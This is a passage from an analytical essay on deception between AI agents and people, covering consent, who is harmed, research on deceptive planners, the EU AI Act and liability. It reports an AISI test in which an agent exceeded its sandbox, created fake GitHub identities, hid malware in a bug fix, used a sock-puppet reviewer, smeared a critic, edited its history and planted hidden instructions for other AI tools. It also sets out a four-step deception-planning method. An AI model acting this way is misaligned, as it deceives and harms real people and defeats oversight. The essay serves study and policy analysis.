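The most direct objection is that deception wrongs the deceived person. The dealer uses the buyer's reasoning to get a decision that the buyer would reject if they knew what the dealer knows. This wrongs the buyer even if car1 never breaks down and the buyer loses no money.

Consent is the best justification for letting agents deceive. People who play Werewolf have agreed to let the others lie to them, and so have traders who join a market whose rules allow bluffing. But consent only counts if the person understood the rules. A buyer who clicked "accept" when installing a shopping agent has not really agreed to let car dealers lie to the agent about a car's brakes.

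Deception also damages trust in honest agents. Sarkadi warns of a "Tragedy of the Digital Commons", in which AI agents pollute the information that everyone shares. The dealer's owner keeps the whole profit from a lie, while every honest dealer has to work harder to convince buyers. A ban on deception would restrain only the agents that obey it, and buyers who rely on it may stop checking cars for themselves. These are the strongest objections to a ban, but without one, buyers and honest dealers pay for protection against other people's lies.

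Sarkadi also reports a result that complicates the argument. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people cooperated more with deceptive machines than with friendly ones. The deceptive machines let people think they were playing a game with another human. The machines lost their advantage when players knew they were machines, so the benefit would probably shrink as the practice became common.

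The third danger is to the people the agents represent. An owner may be held responsible for a lie it did not authorise, and an agent that is good at misleading strangers may also mislead its owner, for example about how hard it tried to get a low price. A defender of bluffing can reply that human sales staff bluff to customers but report honestly to their managers. A programmer can build the same separation into a rule such as ASK1 by listing the hearers it applies to. A language model has no such rule to edit, and training for honesty has so far had mixed results, so the danger is harder to dismiss for these agents.

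### Who loses when one agent deceives another

Suppose the dealer's agent tells the buyer's agent that car1 is safe. The buyer's agent believes this and pays 8,000 from the buyer's account for a car worth 3,000. The agent has a false belief but has lost nothing. The buyer, who never saw the message, has lost 5,000 and is driving an unsafe car, perhaps with passengers. If the company that runs the buyer's agent guarantees its purchases, it covers the 5,000 and will probably recover it from all its customers through higher fees. An honest dealer nearby has also lost a sale.

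This division is a problem for definitions that assume a single victim. Heidenreich reports Mark Simmons's definition of fraud, in which the victim believes a lie, acts on it and loses money or property as a result. Here the agent believes the lie and acts on it, but the buyer loses the money, so under a strict reading neither counts as a victim. The sensible fix is to treat an agent and the person it acts for as one party, so that a lie to the buyer's agent counts as a lie to the buyer.

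On this view, deceiving a machine is wrong when it wrongs a person behind the machine, and otherwise it may be harmless. A security team that sets up a fake server to waste an attacking agent's time deceives the agent, but the attacker had no right to accurate information. Two programs that bluff each other in a simulation wrong nobody. The view assumes that agents have no interests of their own. If an agent did, a lie could wrong it directly, even if its owner lost nothing.

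### Models of deception help both sides

Sarkadi and colleagues describe the prospect of machines that understand other minds and have reasons to deceive them as ethically "dark". They still built such a machine in software and published the code, because detecting machine deception arguably requires a model of how machines deceive. A buyer's agent could run Pars Pro Toto to work out which answers a dishonest dealer would choose, but a dishonest dealer could also run it to deceive buyers.

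Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Deception*, try to formalise what makes deception work on people so that an AI system can detect attempts at it. They invited specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, marketing and psychology to examine 21 factors that contribute to deception. The extended abstract concentrates on two: repeating a falsehood through several channels, and applying pressure through trust, ego, urgency or "social proof" (the impression that other people already agree). Someone else might use the same list to deceive people, a use that fits the paper's subtitle, "How to Exploit a Target".

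Some researchers want agents that invent new deceptions. Benke, Papasimeon and Miller (2021), in *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a planner for military simulations, where standard models of decision-making leave deception out. The agent would work backwards from its goal:

1. Imagine that the opponent is cooperative, and find behaviour by the opponent that would let the agent succeed.
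2. Work out what the opponent would have to believe to behave that way.
3. Look for weaknesses in what the opponent can see or how it reasons that would let the agent create those beliefs.
4. Build these into a plan, carry it out, and plan again if events diverge from it.

The dealer wants the buyer to buy the car without calling a mechanic. The buyer might do so if they believe a mechanic has inspected it recently, and the dealer might be able to create that belief because the buyer can't see the date on the inspection report. Benke and colleagues want the plans to be explainable to military experts, and note that if an honest plan achieves the goal with less effort, the agent will choose it without needing a separate rule. The design therefore restrains a dealer only when lying takes more effort than honesty. Their paper is a proposal and reports no working planner.

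A defender could run such a planner against its own marketplace and close the gaps it found, for example by making dealers show the date of every inspection. Whether publishing the planner helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on how quickly defenders can close those gaps. A marketplace can protect all its buyers by changing one form, but it is harder to teach people when to trust an urgent message. A program that finds new ways of pressuring people therefore seems more dangerous to publish than one that finds gaps in a form.

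### The DAMAS proposal

In a 2024 paper, Sarkadi argues that deception should be studied on a much larger scale. He counts 1,480 AI publications from 2000 to the start of 2022 with "deception" in the title or abstract, compared with 10,493 for "trust", and complains that most work on deception covers only a narrow part of it. For instance, a logic of lying leaves out degrees of trust, and a game-theoretic model leaves out what the agents know. He proposes DAMAS, a framework that would combine these approaches in one simulated society of humans and machines.

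Some DAMAS models would represent individual conversations, including what each agent thinks the other believes. Others would represent whole populations, for example to study how the cost of lying affects the number of liars. Researchers could add new kinds of agent without redesigning the rest. Human analysts would then use the simulations to explain real cases by comparing rival hypotheses, a practice from intelligence work that Sarkadi says analysts find tedious and mentally demanding to do by hand.

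The explanations would be stories supported by evidence, following a method developed by Floris Bex. Suppose a buyer's agent bought car1 after reading that it was safe. The possible stories are that the dealer lied, that the dealer misread the inspection report, or that a listing service changed the dealer's words. An analyst would check each story against the messages and the report, and would also ask counterfactual questions, such as whether the agent would have bought car1 if the dealer had said nothing. The best story is the one that explains the most evidence.

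Sarkadi defends "trustworthy deceptive AI" for the benefit of society, as long as it follows principles such as value alignment and transparency. An agent that tells its target it is lying won't deceive the target, but it can be transparent to someone else, such as a regulator who can inspect its goals. The target, who can't inspect them, then has to trust the regulator.

The main objection to DAMAS is that it would also help deceivers test their methods. A library of deceptive agents, with tools that explain why each one succeeded or failed, would be useful to someone preparing to deceive real people. Sarkadi in effect answers that deceptive machines are coming anyway and that society will handle them badly if it doesn't understand them.

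That answer is persuasive about the danger, since a language model can already deceive people without DAMAS and publishing the framework may add little to what attackers can do. But it weakens the case for the benefit, because DAMAS explains agents through beliefs and intentions that its designers write down, and nobody can read those off a language model. Sarkadi also hopes that the framework could make intelligence analysis free of bias. This is too optimistic, because he warns elsewhere in the same paper that building it on a biased theory of deception would produce errors. DAMAS does not yet exist, so nobody has compared its explanations with those of experienced analysts.

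### A test agent and an open-source maintainer

In the summer of 2026, a language-model agent tried to deceive a real person without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the challenge with seven models and lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

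In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 decided to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds details from the technical report. The agent hid the malware in what looked like an ordinary bug fix, and a second account, posing as an independent reviewer, vouched for it. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied it, then swapped in a new version of the malware while claiming to have corrected an accident. According to SC Media, the agent also used a fake account to try to discredit that user, Sinan Can Demir. Demir had warned the maintainer, who refused the code.

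The bug fix was a lie about what the code did. The false reviewer added social proof, because the maintainer would think two people had judged the code safe when both were the same agent. Social proof is one of the factors that Masters and colleagues are trying to formalise. The formula of da Silva and colleagues for combining beliefs would also count the one agent as two sources.

The target here was a person, but some of the other actions came closer to communication between agents. The agent planted hidden instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read and carry them out, which is more like a disguised `achieve` than a false `tell`. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. AISI doesn't describe those messages as deceptive.

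The case shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. The 10 runs can't give a rate for ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately opened internet access, had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and had not told the agents to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but agents also acted outside the rules in runs where they had the necessary instructions. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort, so they are not 19 independent examples. AISI has found no real-world harm.

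It is also unclear how far the agent recognised that it was acting against real people. The technical report, as quoted by Willison, leaves this open, and iTnews reports that the agent considered in its written reasoning whether its surroundings were real. If it thought the maintainer was part of the test, it still lied under Sakama and colleagues' definition, because it intended whoever read its messages to believe something false. But the case would then be weaker evidence that it was willing to deceive real people. Almost everything known about the agent's behaviour comes from AISI, which declined an interview with Scientific American but plans an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

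### What Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act forbids certain uses of AI outright, and one of these prohibitions, in Article 5(1)(a), concerns deception. It has applied since February 2025. Nobody may market, put into service or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
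- The objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

Because of the words "or effect", a regulator need not always prove that anyone wanted the distortion. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, add that the provider need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 likewise treat false or misleading information as deceptive if its objective or effect is to deceive people and undermine their free choice. Whether a technique was used "purposefully" is still open to dispute when an agent learned it in training and no human chose it.

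The Act protects the decisions of persons, so its reach depends on who decides to buy car1. On a plain reading:

| What happens | Does Article 5(1)(a) apply? |
|---|---|
| The dealer's agent lies to a human buyer, who buys car1 | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
| The dealer's agent lies to the buyer's agent, which repeats the claim, and the buyer decides | Arguably, because the lie still distorts a person's decision |
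| The dealer's agent lies to the buyer's agent, which buys car1 without asking | Doubtful, because the lie distorts only the agent's decision |

In the last case, the buyer decided to delegate the purchase before the lie, so the lie could not have distorted that decision. The harm may be just as great, and the article counts harm to "another person", but it requires that some person's behaviour be distorted first. The buyer would have to rely on other law, such as the law on fraud or misleading sales practices. The more people delegate, the more deception the article will fail to cover.

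The Conversation's 2023 article *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans* proposed a much broader rule, under which regulators would by default treat any system capable of deception as either high-risk, which brings special requirements, or an unacceptable risk, which means a ban. This would cover the third row, but it would also cover honest agents, because a helpful dealer needs to predict what a buyer will conclude as much as a dishonest one does. A ban on capability would rule out most useful language models, so a rule based on conduct and harm is more practical, even with its gap.

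### Who is responsible

An agent can't pay compensation, so responsibility has to fall on people or companies. In the survey AIhub reports, respondents usually blamed third parties such as developers for the robot lies they found unacceptable. Blaming a developer is reasonable when the developer wrote the lie into the program, as with a dealer that follows ASK1, but less obviously so when nobody wrote it in.

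*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research, attributes deceptive behaviour to an incentive to deceive, the capability to do it, and an external condition that triggers it. A developer has most control over capability and training incentives, while whoever deploys the agent chooses its task, access and supervision. The survey claims that a system with enough capability and incentive will "inevitably" deceive when triggered. AISI's results don't seem to fit this claim. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in only 9 of its 43 runs, though conditions varied between runs.

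In the maintainer case, Anthropic trained the model, and AISI set a very hard task, gave the agent open internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, and that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access after judging it acceptable for earlier models. Neither party asked for deception, but AISI could easily have limited that access. After this report, other evaluators can no longer call such behaviour unforeseeable.

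A chain of agents makes blame harder to assign. Suppose the dealer's agent truthfully says that car1 passed its inspection last spring. A listing agent mistakenly but honestly shortens this to "car1 is safe", the buyer's agent repeats it, and the buyer pays for the car. No agent lied, but if the dealer's agent expected the listing agent to shorten its message this way, it deceived the buyer through two honest intermediaries.

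One workable rule would make each operator liable to the buyer for its own agent's false statements, whatever the agent believed, and let operators recover their losses from each other. The buyer could then claim from the listing company without proving anyone's intention. The listing company would have a reason to keep the dealer's exact words or to get the dealer's promise that the car is safe. The rule would be hard on a small operator whose agent lies because of how a large developer trained it, so the operator would also need a claim against the developer. Like any test of public commitments, the rule would not cover a dealer that sells directly and says nothing false.

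### What message logs and identity checks can establish

To apply any such rule, an investigator needs to know who said what. A log of messages and a check on who controls each account answer different parts of that question:

| Question | Message log | Identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Which account made the statement? | Yes, if the sender can't alter the log | No, but it can show who is behind the account |
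| Was the statement false? | Only with separate evidence, such as an inspection | No |
| Did the agent believe it? | Not directly, though contradictory messages are a clue | No |
| Are two supporters independent? | Perhaps, from their timing and wording | It can reveal a shared owner, but not secret cooperation |

The log has to be outside the agent's control. When someone challenged the malicious code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity on GitHub to make it look harmless. AISI could reconstruct the events from its own transcripts of the runs, which it searched with automated tools and expert readers, but the maintainer had only the public record. Even AISI first noticed the problem from unusual traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, not from anything the agent wrote.

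A log should also keep the original words and every step they passed through. If a buyer's agent written in Jason hears a dealer's claim about car1 through a listing agent, it will record the listing agent as the source, not the dealer. An investigator who had only the belief base would then blame the wrong agent.

An agent's written reasoning can add evidence about its intentions. The reasoning traces iTnews describes record the agent's doubts about whether the test was real, which no message to the maintainer would have revealed. But an agent may write reasoning that doesn't match how it reached its decision, so a plan to deceive in a trace is stronger evidence of intent than the absence of one is evidence against it.

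An identity check would probably have stopped the false reviewer, since both accounts led back to one agent. It wouldn't have made the code any safer, and a dealer that proves its identity can still lie about car1. Identity checks also disadvantage people with good reasons to stay anonymous, including many open-source contributors. In AISI's tests, later agents picked up accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so even a perfect record of who opened an account would not have shown which agent was using it.
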